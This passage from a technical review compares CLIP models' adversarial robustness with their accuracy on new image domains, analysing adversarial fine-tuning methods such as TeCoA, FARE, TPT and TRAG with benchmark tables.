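ImageNet-P tests stability by applying small changes to an image, such as a gradual tilt, and counting how often the model's answer flips. On a scale where AlexNet's flip rate is 100, the standard ViT-B/16 scored 33 and CLIP scored 65, so CLIP's answers flipped about twice as often.

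Surprisingly, CLIP scored lower than the standard model (25.8% against 36.4%) on Stylized ImageNet, in which software repaints photographs with the textures of paintings while keeping the outlines. The same CLIP model had a large lead on ImageNet-R, which contains real paintings and other renditions. CLIP's advantage evidently doesn't extend to every change of style.

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does badly on synthetic shifts because its training data lacks such images. This is plausible for stylised photographs, but images like those in ImageNet-C are easy to find online, as the work on LAION-C showed. Wang and colleagues also removed test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a public collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. They take this as a sign that similar training images help CLIP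 on natural shifts. But the removed photographs may just have been typical, easy examples of their classes.

The two kinds of model also differ in their training data and training method. The standard ViT-B/16 was probably pretrained on a larger labelled dataset, since 84.2% is very high for that network with ImageNet alone. The comparison can therefore show that good results on renditions and resistance to attack don't always occur together, but not which difference in training causes the gap.

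### Results across many CLIP models

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, studied a much larger sample of 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 image models not trained on captions. They used ImageNet-X, which labels how ImageNet's validation photographs are unusual, for instance in pose or background. For each of ten such factors, they measured whether a model did better than expected from its overall accuracy.

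CLIP models were more robust than the others on six factors: subcategory, texture, colour, shape, and objects that appear unusually small or unusually large. They were less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, a 2023 paper from the same group, found the same six advantages with 51 zero-shot models, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few particular versions of CLIP.

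Training data affected which kinds of change the models were robust to. Models trained on LAION were more robust to changes in shape, while those trained on OpenAI's data were more robust to changes in background and pose. So even within ordinary photographs, robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

Tu and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, but they did test whether models rely on shape or texture. They used images with the outline of one object and the texture of another, and counted how often the correct answers followed the outline. CLIP models relied on shape more than the other groups did, which is closer to how people see. However, the CLIP ViT-B/32 had 0% accuracy under white-box BIM in the RoZ tests despite its shape score of 0.575, so relying on shape does not necessarily make a model resistant to faint changes to the pixels.

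SigLIP 2 did best on nearly every set of difficult images in the 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues. The audit included no pixel-level attacks, so it can't show whether SigLIP 2 is also harder to attack than CLIP.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports a model, ΔCLIP, that does well on new domains and is also harder to attack. Its developers used adversarial examples throughout its training on diverse image-text data, instead of hardening a finished CLIP. On unaltered images, its zero-shot accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary CLIP models. Under attack, it scored about 75 points higher than FARE, the next-best model in the comparison, on a dataset of car models. A model can therefore have both cross-domain accuracy and resistance to attack, at least against the attacks in that study. However, ΔCLIP's resistance came from training against attacks, and could not have been inferred from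 a good score on sketches.

### Learned prompts

Several methods adapt CLIP to be more accurate on new data but are not designed to make it harder to attack. Comparing how easily the same model can be attacked before and after such a change is another way to approach the question.

CLIP-Auto, which Wang and colleagues built for RoZ, searches for a better four-word phrase to place before the class name, starting from "A photo of a". At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would most reduce the classification error on ImageNet's labelled training images, and tries the best candidates. One search produced "lovely picture show the". The final classifier averages the text embeddings of 7 to 186 such prompts, depending on the encoder.

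| Test, ViT-B/16 | CLIP | CLIP-Auto |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.5% | 48.4% |
| NES, 8/255 | 42.8% | 40.3% |
| White-box BIM, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The learned prompts helped mainly on ImageNet, whose labels guided the search for them. They made little difference on the other domains or under attack. With a ViT-B/32, accuracy under NES rose from 41.0% to 43.7%, so the small drop with the ViT-B/16 was not consistent across encoders. Wang and colleagues conclude that the image encoder matters far more than the prompt, and CLIP-Auto leaves that encoder unchanged.

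Several successors to the prompt-learning method CoOp are designed to preserve more of CLIP's general ability. CoCoOp adjusts the prompt to each image, MaPLe adds trainable embeddings to both encoders, and PromptSRC penalises differences between the adapted model and the original. Tu and colleagues found that CoOp and PromptSRC largely preserved CLIP's strengths and weaknesses across the ImageNet-X factors. CoOp also left CLIP's reliance on shape almost unchanged, at 0.549 for the ViT-B/32.

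That study included no attacks, so CLIP-Auto is the most similar method here that was tested against them. Its results suggest that CoOp would give little protection against a white-box attacker, because CoOp also leaves the image encoder unchanged. The inference is weaker for MaPLe, which changes how the image encoder processes a picture. Researchers have also trained prompts specifically on adversarial examples, but those are defences, not methods for generalising to new domains.

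### Weight averaging after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raises CLIP's accuracy there but can cost it accuracy on other domains. WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembling for fine-tuning) is a simple remedy. It keeps the original weights $\theta_0$, fine-tunes a copy to get $\theta_1$, and then averages the two networks weight by weight:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

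Setting α = 0 gives zero-shot CLIP, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Values in between often keep most of the ImageNet gain while recovering accuracy on other domains. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than CLIP.

When Tu and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods, WiSE-FT raised overall accuracy and improved detection of images from unknown classes, but slightly weakened robustness to unusually large objects. They did not attack the averaged models, so their results don't show how robust WiSE-FT is to adversarial attacks.

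We also can't infer WiSE-FT's robustness to attack from CLIP's near-zero scores. Unlike a learned prompt, WiSE-FT changes the image encoder, and averaging two networks that are easy to attack could in principle produce one that behaves differently from both. WiSE-FT isn't designed to resist attacks, so a large improvement would be surprising, but a proper test would have to attack the averaged network itself.

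### Test-time prompt tuning

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adapts the prompt separately for each test image and needs no labels. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, describe the procedure and also test it under attack. It has four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the image, for instance by cropping it or mixing several simple edits. With the original, this gives a batch of 64 views.
2. Classify every view and keep those with the most confident predictions.
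3. Average these predictions, and adjust the prompt by one training step so that the average becomes more confident.
4. Classify the image with the adjusted prompt.

The measure of confidence is the entropy $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class *c*. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and largest when all classes are equally likely.

Sheng and colleagues tested TPT and related methods on ImageNet and four of its variants (V2, A, R and Sketch), using CLIP with a ResNet-50 and a seven-step PGD attack at 1/255. C-TPT is a version of TPT designed to give more realistic confidence values. MTA looks for the densest group among the embeddings of the altered copies, without changing the prompt.

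| Method | Clean accuracy, average of five sets | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| TPT | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| C-TPT | 46.2% | 0.4% |
| MTA | 47.1% | 20.3% |
| Average over all views, without tuning | 42.7% | 29.5% |

TPT and MTA improved accuracy on clean images by almost the same amount, but their scores under attack are 20 points apart. Simple averaging lowered clean accuracy but had the highest score under attack. Among these methods, a gain on new domains does not predict the effect on attacked images.

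The attacks targeted plain CLIP, so the scores of MTA and averaging could be much lower under an adaptive attack. TPT's low score could not be higher under one, because an attacker who knows TPT is in use can do at least as well as one who doesn't.

Under a stronger attack (4/255, with a ViT-B/16), TPT's accuracy was even lower, at 0.0% on seven specialised datasets, including pets, flowers and satellite images. (For an eighth, aircraft models, the published table repeats clean accuracy as robust accuracy, which makes the averages too high.) *SS-TPT* (2026) reports the same pattern over ten datasets, where TPT raised clean accuracy from 55.8% to 56.5% and accuracy under attack from 0.8% to 1.3%.

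Sheng and colleagues trace the failure to the quantity that TPT minimises. If $B$ is the set of views it keeps, $p^b$ the prediction for view *b* and $\bar p$ the average prediction, then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\Big(H(p^b)+\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big)$$

The first term is small when each view has a confident prediction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is small when every view agrees with the average. On a clean image, the confident views mostly agree, so the second term has little effect. An attacked image often has a very confident wrong prediction, so it enters the set $B$ and distorts the average. TPT then pulls the better predictions of the altered copies towards the wrong answer. R-TPT, a defensive variant of TPT, drops the second term.

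TPT did better against three alternatives to PGD. On the flowers dataset, with a ResNet-50, it scored between 10.8% and 14.2% under these attacks, while plain CLIP scored between 0.4% and 4.8%. Two of the three, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, look for the smallest change that causes an error. They may leave the image just across the boundary between two classes, where a small change to the prompt can restore the correct label. PGD uses the full budget to push the image further, and TPT scored 0.0% against it on the same dataset.

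*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) lists a method called "TPT-Ensemble" with 29.5% accuracy under attack on the same five ImageNet sets. Its scores are identical to those that Sheng and colleagues report for averaging without any prompt tuning, so the figure does not measure the robustness of TPT itself, despite the method's name.

TPT can improve accuracy under attack when the encoder is already hardened. Sheng and colleagues applied it to a ViT-B/32 hardened with TeCoA, and attacked the model at 4/255 before the adaptation. Excluding the faulty aircraft column, average accuracy under attack rose from 14.0% to 18.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 37.3% to 36.4%. TPT therefore helped more against this attack when the model already had some resistance, though an attacker who accounted for the prompt tuning might remove the gain.

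## What does adversarial fine-tuning do to accuracy on new domains?

Adversarial fine-tuning usually makes CLIP less accurate on unaltered images from datasets it wasn't fine-tuned on. The loss is small on sketches and other renditions, but large on satellite images and unusual photographs. The model's added resistance to attack carries over to new domains, but very unevenly.

### TeCoA and FARE step by step

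TeCoA and FARE both continue training CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples and leave the text encoder alone. TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, needs labelled images, usually from ImageNet. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of photographs and the text embeddings of all 1,000 class prompts.
2. Attack each photograph with PGD, so that the current encoder gives the correct class as little probability as possible.
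3. Adjust the encoder so that it gives the correct class more probability on the attacked photographs.

With $z$ for the attacked version of an image $x$, $y$ for its class and the rest of the notation as before, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi,z,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}$$

Training looks for the encoder $\phi$ with the lowest total loss when every $z$ is the worst image within the budget ε.

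FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses no labels and no text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and uses that copy's embedding of the clean image as the target. PGD searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from this target, and training then pulls the embedding back. The loss for an image $x$ is the largest squared distance that any allowed perturbation can cause:

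$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

The attacker is also allowed to leave the image unchanged, so a low loss means the new encoder produces almost the same output for clean images as the original did.

Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, made two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

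*Robust CLIP* argues that TeCoA has two weaknesses. Its loss uses only the 1,000 ImageNet class texts, so it does not constrain an image's similarity to any other text, such as the name of an aircraft model. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an embedding, so TeCoA can change that length without affecting its loss. This is harmless for zero-shot classification, but LLaVA uses the embeddings without normalising them. With a TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA's captioning score on clean photographs fell from 115.5 to 98.4, compared with 109.9 for FARE.

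### What FARE's bound guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove a bound on how much fine-tuning can change the similarity between an image and a text. With $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ for the fine-tuned encoder, it is

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

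Suppose an image's original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.1. Then no similarity can change by more than 0.02. In the earlier cat example, the similarities were 0.27 for "cat" and 0.24 for "dog". Changes of 0.02 could bring them to 0.25 and 0.26, which would change the label to "dog". The label is guaranteed to stay the same only if its lead is more than twice the bound, so here the embedding would have to move by less than 0.075.

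The bound holds for any text, including class names not used in training. It also holds for any two image embeddings, so it covers the distance that FARE minimises, which is between an attacked image's new embedding and the clean image's original one.

The bound on the perturbation does not limit how far an image's embedding moves. Training keeps that distance small for ImageNet photographs, at least against ten steps of PGD, but nothing in the procedure keeps it small for satellite images.

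### Clean accuracy after hardening

Schlarmann and colleagues used each method to fine-tune CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks of the same size, which reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to practically zero on every dataset.

| Test data | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
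| ImageNet (training data) | 74.9% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 62.3% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9% | 80.1% | 85.5% | 58.8% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 45.2% | 38.3% |
| Caltech101 | 83.3% | 80.7% | 84.8% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 63.7% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 60.7% | 69.1% | 35.0% | 35.6% |
| Pet breeds | 93.2% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 69.7% | 68.3% |
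| Flowers | 79.2% | 51.8% | 70.6% | 27.6% | 31.2% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 50.1% | 70.5% | 22.2% | 26.0% |
| Aircraft models | 31.8% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Textures | 55.2% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 26.1% | 25.4% | 12.8% | 6.2% |
| PCAM (tissue images) | 52.0% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Average without ImageNet | 73.1% | 60.0% | 67.0% | 43.6% | 43.1% |

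Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test cross-domain generalisation in the strict sense, because they show ImageNet classes in other styles. Fine-tuning with FARE barely changes accuracy on them, with a loss of 2.4 points on ImageNet-R and a gain of 0.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. Fine-tuning with TeCoA lowers accuracy by 7.8 and 1.2 points respectively, even though it raises accuracy on ImageNet itself by 5.3 points.

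On the other datasets, the classes change as well. The flower, car and aircraft datasets require the model to tell apart many similar classes that are mostly missing from ImageNet. TeCoA loses 27 to 28 points on flowers and cars and 18 on aircraft, while FARE loses 5 to 9 points on these datasets. This pattern fits the explanation that TeCoA protects only the ImageNet class texts.

On EuroSAT, however, both methods lose about 37 points. Overfitting to ImageNet's labels can't explain FARE's loss, because FARE never uses class names. EuroSAT accounts for nearly half of FARE's average loss, so the average alone gives the false impression of a mild decline on every dataset.

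### How far the protection carries over

FARE's accuracy under attack is 46.1% on ImageNet, 56.5% on ImageNet-R and 6.2% on EuroSAT. The ImageNet-R score is higher mainly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. A fairer comparison is the share of its clean accuracy that FARE keeps under attack, which is 62% on ImageNet, 66% on ImageNet-R and 64% on ImageNet-Sketch. The resistance FARE learned from photographs therefore carries over to drawings and paintings with almost no loss.

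On EuroSAT, only 24% of the clean accuracy remains. That leaves 6.2%, which is below the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten classes. The share is similarly low for aircraft models, at 22%, even though the images are ordinary photographs. On STL-10, it is 91%. How easily CLIP can tell the classes apart seems to matter at least as much as the style of the images.

Under attack, TeCoA is 16.2 percentage points more accurate than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA used in fine-tuning. The lead shrinks to 6.9 points on sketches and 2.3 on ImageNet-R. On average over the 13 other datasets, it is half a point, which could be due to chance.

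The PCAM scores should not count as robustness, because a model that gives every image the same answer scores about 50% on this two-class test under any attack. Undefended CLIP scores only 52.0% on clean images, but its answers vary and an attacker can flip them all, so it scores 0.0% under attack. A rise from 0% to 50% may therefore mean only that the model has stopped distinguishing the classes.

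A single dataset can decide a close comparison. When FARE and TeCoA are both trained and attacked at 4/255, FARE's average is half a point higher, but without PCAM the difference is less than 0.1 points.

### Testing on a domain left out of training

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, studied the same question with ordinary classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 on several labelled domains, weighting clean and attacked images equally in the loss, and tested it on a domain they had left out. They used a budget of 2/255 and ran AutoAttack. Their datasets included PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs), VLCS (four photograph collections combined) and tissue images from five hospitals.

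| Data | Clean, new domain, ordinary training | Clean, new domain, adversarial training | Attacked, training domains | Attacked, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Office-Home | 58.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| Hospitals | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

The last two columns are for adversarial training. With ordinary training, accuracy under attack in the new domain was below 1% on every dataset.

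Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. Their results support this on PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, where the model kept 65% to 75% of its clean accuracy under attack in the new domain, six or seven points less than in the training domains. On TerraIncognita, however, that share fell from 74% at familiar camera locations to 14% at new ones, and adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. The hospital result of 61% is weaker than it looks, because the task again has two classes and a constant answer would score not far below that.

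A stronger form of adversarial training, TRADES, also penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image. On PACS, it raised accuracy under attack in the new domain to 58.0% and lowered clean accuracy there to 72.3%. The trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack appeared in unseen domains as well as familiar ones.

Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether the distance between domains, measured from the images alone by FID, predicts where protection from randomised smoothing will fail. Photographs were the furthest of the four PACS domains from the other three, yet certified robustness to scaling and shifting the image carried over best to photographs.

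### A benchmark of 706 hardened classifiers

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran more than 60,000 such tests on 706 models, mostly classifiers trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For ImageNet, they attacked images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, as well as images with 15 types of corruption, using a perturbation budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy averaged 27 percentage points lower on these images than on the standard test set.

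Under most shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted images rose almost linearly with standard robust accuracy. If the ImageNet line is extended to 100% standard robust accuracy, it predicts only 43% on shifted images. No existing model is close to 100%, so the 43% is a worrying extrapolation of the current trend more than a limit. Some shifts were much worse than average, such as fog, where ten more points of standard robust accuracy on ImageNet added only about one point on the foggy photographs.

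Li, Wang and colleagues also write that more robust models lose more under a shift, which is true in percentage points. In their main CIFAR-10 table, the best model fell from 70.7% to 44.4% and the weakest from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the best model kept 63% of its score and the weakest kept 58%, so the best model's larger drop is mostly due to its higher starting score.

The benchmark also includes CARD-Deck, a leading method for corrupted images that uses no adversarial training. On shifted CIFAR-10 images, its clean accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 64.6% for a smaller network with standard adversarial training. Under attack, its accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 30.2% for the smaller network.

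These classifiers learned from one labelled dataset, so the slopes and limits do not apply directly to CLIP. For an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, the best evidence is still a table like the one for FARE that lists results for each test dataset separately.

### Keeping the new model close to the original

Several successors to TeCoA keep its labels and add a penalty for departing from the original CLIP. The review *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025) describes one of these, PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), which penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's class probabilities for an attacked image and the original CLIP's probabilities for the same image. It also penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

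*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares PMG-AFT with TeCoA on a ViT-B/32 at 2/255. Over 15 datasets other than ImageNet, PMG-AFT averaged 53.6% on clean images and 32.0% under attack, while TeCoA averaged 48.8% and 26.5%. A better training method can therefore improve both scores, although PMG-AFT and TeCoA are both still less accurate on clean images than the original CLIP.

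TGA-ZSR uses the model's attention maps, which show how similar each region of an image is to the text of the class. An attack tends to shift this map away from the object. TGA-ZSR therefore trains the model to match its map for an attacked image to the original CLIP's map for the clean image. It also penalises differences between the two models' maps for clean images. Yu and colleagues, who developed the method, reported accuracy 23.84 points higher than FARE's under PGD at 1/255 and 3.41 points lower on clean images.

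That gain depends heavily on the attack. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet with its published code. Its accuracy was 37.9% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 but 0.07% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. TeCoA fell only from 33.8% to 32.2% in the same tests. Waseda and colleagues also found that TGA-ZSR did worse than TeCoA under AutoAttack, with 10.3% accuracy at 4/255 compared with 21.8%.

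Comp-TGA, an extended version of TGA-ZSR, adds a second map based on the prompt "This is not a photo of a {class}" to separate the object from its background. *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that Comp-TGA improves zero-shot robust accuracy by 11.95% over earlier methods, compared with 9.58% for TGA-ZSR. Given TGA-ZSR's results under AutoAttack, the PGD scores of both versions need a second test before they count as evidence of robustness.

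LAAT, another method in Xu and Sun's review, spreads CLIP's text embeddings of class names apart before adversarial training. These embeddings originally lie close together, so an attacker has only a small difference between class scores to overcome. Spreading them apart can distort their meaning, and a later method, TIMA, adds a penalty to prevent this.

### Captions instead of labels

QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning) replaces each ImageNet photograph's class label with a caption of about 50 words written by a vision-language chat model. Its loss is the sum of FARE's distance to the original embedding and CLIP's matching loss between the attacked images and their captions. The attack used in training alters each image to increase both terms.

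Waseda and colleagues, who developed QT-AFT, investigated why this might help. Clean ImageNet photographs have an average cosine similarity of 0.313 to their captions. TeCoA's attack lowers this to 0.203, and QT-AFT's lowers it to 0.091. An encoder trained with QT-AFT therefore has to withstand attacks on the colours, surroundings and other details the caption mentions, as well as on the main object.

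With a ViT-B/16 and AutoAttack at 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 25.8% under attack and 51.6% on clean images over 16 datasets, compared with 22.4% and 50.3% for FARE. When Waseda and colleagues replaced the captions with class labels, its scores fell to 23.3% and 49.7%, so most of the gain came from the captions. On sketches, QT-AFT was about three points better than FARE both on clean images and under attack. On ImageNet-R, it matched FARE on clean images and was four points better under attack. On clean satellite images, it scored 19.2%, lower than FARE's 21.9%.

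Waseda and colleagues also removed certain kinds of words from the captions. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered average accuracy under attack by 1.5 points. Removing nouns lowered it further, but raised the score on textures from 14.6% to 20.8%. They attribute this rise to texture classes having adjectives as names, but the result is shaky because the rise may amount to only six images. All the texture scores of the QT-AFT variants are multiples of 1/96, which suggests a sample of 96 images.

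With the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT has lower overall accuracy under attack than FARE (24.7% against 25.5%), again because of PCAM. Without PCAM, QT-AFT is ahead, at 24.3% against 23.5%. On PCAM's clean tissue images, QT-AFT scored 60.7% and FARE 48.0%, so QT-AFT had some ability to recognise tumours that the attack could remove. FARE still scored 48.0% under attack.

### Web images instead of ImageNet

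Xing and colleagues' AdvFLYP fine-tunes on a million image-text pairs from LAION-400M instead of ImageNet, using the same matching task as CLIP's original training. The attack perturbs a batch of 256 images at once to make them match the wrong texts, and the encoder then learns to match them to the right ones. The full version adds penalties for changes in the matching probabilities and in the embeddings.

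The full version, with a ViT-B/32, averaged 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 across 14 datasets, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT and 32.2% for TeCoA. Its clean accuracy was 55.8%, higher than theirs but about six points lower than the original CLIP's. The penalty on probabilities raised accuracy under attack from 34.9% to 37.4%, and the penalty on embeddings raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5%.

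Xing and colleagues also tested how well the protection holds when ImageNet's classes appear in other kinds of images. They used ten steps of PGD at 1/255:

| Test set | CLIP, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | PMG-AFT, attacked | AdvFLYP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 61.74% | 52.43% | 39.42% | 31.15% |
| ImageNet-R | 65.10% | 59.94% | 60.40% | 40.95% | 42.45% |
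| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47% | 36.91% | 37.07% | 25.07% | 25.36% |
| ObjectNet | 33.28% | 21.47% | 22.36% | 9.61% | 10.72% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71% | 12.32% | 13.32% | 3.01% | 4.04% |

PMG-AFT is two points more accurate than the original CLIP on ImageNet's clean photographs, but less accurate on all the other sets. The largest losses are on other sets of photographs. Accuracy falls by more than half on the difficult pictures in ImageNet-A and by about a third on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions. It falls by only 5.2 points on renditions and 2.6 points on sketches, so testing an adversarially fine-tuned model only on ImageNet and drawings would miss most of the loss in accuracy. Jia and colleagues' audit also found that robust CLIP was less accurate than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A.

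Training on web images barely changed this. Under attack, PMG-AFT leads AdvFLYP by eight points on ImageNet but not on the other four sets, which supports Xing and colleagues' view that PMG-AFT partly fits ImageNet itself. But AdvFLYP leads by at most 1.5 points on those four sets, and it loses almost as much clean accuracy as PMG-AFT. AdvFLYP's training data probably also included tens of thousands of drawings and other renditions, which are common in LAION, so ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were probably not new domains for it.

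### Choosing which changes to penalise

TRAG (textual response-aware guidance), the method of Cui, Guan and Zhang, starts from the observation that some changes to an embedding do no harm. Let Δ be the difference between the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one, both scaled to length 1. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the text embeddings of two classes, the lead of class *i* over class *j* changes by

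$$(v_i-v_j)\cdot\Delta$$

A change perpendicular to $v_i-v_j$ doesn't affect the lead of class $i$ over class $j$. FARE penalises changes in all directions equally, so part of its penalty falls on directions that don't separate any classes. PMG-AFT matches class probabilities, which mainly penalises changes in directions that separate the training classes and may miss changes in directions that separate other classes.

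TRAG estimates the useful directions from the text encoder. It makes tiny changes to the input of known texts and calculates the directions in which their embeddings move most. It then penalises changes to an image embedding more heavily in those directions, giving the most weight to the texts most relevant to the image. The penalty is $\Delta^{\top}M_x\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the embedding and the matrix $M_x$ holds the weights for image $x$. TRAG adds this penalty to an ordinary classification loss with ImageNet labels.

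Cui and colleagues include ImageNet in their published averages, although the models trained on it, so the first two columns below leave it out. AGFT, another recent method, uses the original CLIP's class probabilities instead of labels.

| Method, ViT-B/32 at 2/255 | Clean, 15 datasets | Attacked, 15 datasets | ImageNet-R, clean | ImageNet-Sketch, clean | EuroSAT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
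| Original CLIP | 65.9% | 0.4% | 66.3% | 40.8% | 43.7% |
| TeCoA | 48.8% | 26.5% | 49.3% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.6% | 32.0% | 54.9% | 33.7% | 22.9% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.7% | 57.5% | 35.6% | 17.6% |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 30.2% | 56.1% | 34.5% | 11.1% |
| AGFT | 56.1% | 33.7% | 58.4% | 36.6% | 19.3% |
| TRAG | 58.8% | 34.7% | 61.5% | 41.4% | 22.8% |

TRAG has the highest score on both averages and keeps all of CLIP's accuracy on sketches. Under attack, it leads AGFT by one point on these 15 datasets, but by nearly nine on ImageNet. FARE is slightly more accurate than TRAG on clean images of cars, flowers and aircraft. Every method in the table loses about half or more of CLIP's accuracy on satellite images.

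The ranking of the methods is less certain than the table suggests. PMG-AFT is more accurate than QT-AFT under attack in the table, but Waseda and colleagues found the reverse with a larger encoder at 4/255. For FARE at 1/255 on a ViT-B/32, Cui and colleagues report 38.7% accuracy under attack, whereas Xing and colleagues measured 21.0% under AutoAttack. Different datasets explain part of that gap, but the training settings probably matter too. Each new method does best in tests run by its own developers, who may have tuned the competing methods less carefully.

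### The price of a larger training budget

The perturbation budget used in training has a larger effect on clean accuracy than most of the differences between methods. Cui and colleagues trained and attacked each model at the same budget. These averages include ImageNet, and the original CLIP scores 65.6% on the same clean images:

| Budget | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | TRAG, clean | TRAG, attacked |
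|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3% | 38.4% | 61.9% | 38.7% | 63.7% | 44.4% |
| 2/255 | 49.2% | 26.3% | 57.1% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 35.1% |
| 3/255 | 42.9% | 18.9% | 52.5% | 22.8% | 56.4% | 28.1% |
| 4/255 | 37.5% | 14.0% | 47.7% | 17.9% | 54.6% | 22.2% |

With a training budget of 1/255, TRAG lowers clean accuracy by about two points. At 4/255, TRAG lowers it by 11 points and TeCoA by 28. Accuracy under attack decreases down the table because the attacks get stronger along with the training budget, so these scores don't show whether a larger budget helps against a given attack.

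Training a model against stronger attacks than it is expected to face lowers its accuracy on clean images and may not make it more robust to the weaker attacks. In Schlarmann and colleagues' ViT-L/14 results, raising the size of the training attacks from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by about six points for both FARE and TeCoA. Against attacks of 2/255, FARE's average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 45.9%, but TeCoA's fell from 43.6% to 42.3%. Against attacks of 4/255, both improved, FARE from 20.5% to 32.4% and TeCoA from 27.0% to 31.9%.

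## Why does an improvement in one kind of robustness often leave the other unchanged?

Cross-domain generalisation depends on how a model behaves on images from a new domain, while adversarial robustness depends on how it behaves on images an attacker can make by slightly altering a familiar photograph. These two sets of images lie in different parts of image space, so neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. The features a model uses and its training objective help explain why one often improves without the other.

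### Sketches lie far outside the attacker's reach

An attack with a budget of 4/255 can change an image of 224 by 224 pixels by an ℓ2 distance of at most 6.1. If redrawing a photograph as a sketch changes half of its 150,528 pixel values by half the brightness scale, the ℓ2 distance is $0.5\times\sqrt{75{,}264}$, or about 137, more than 20 times as large.

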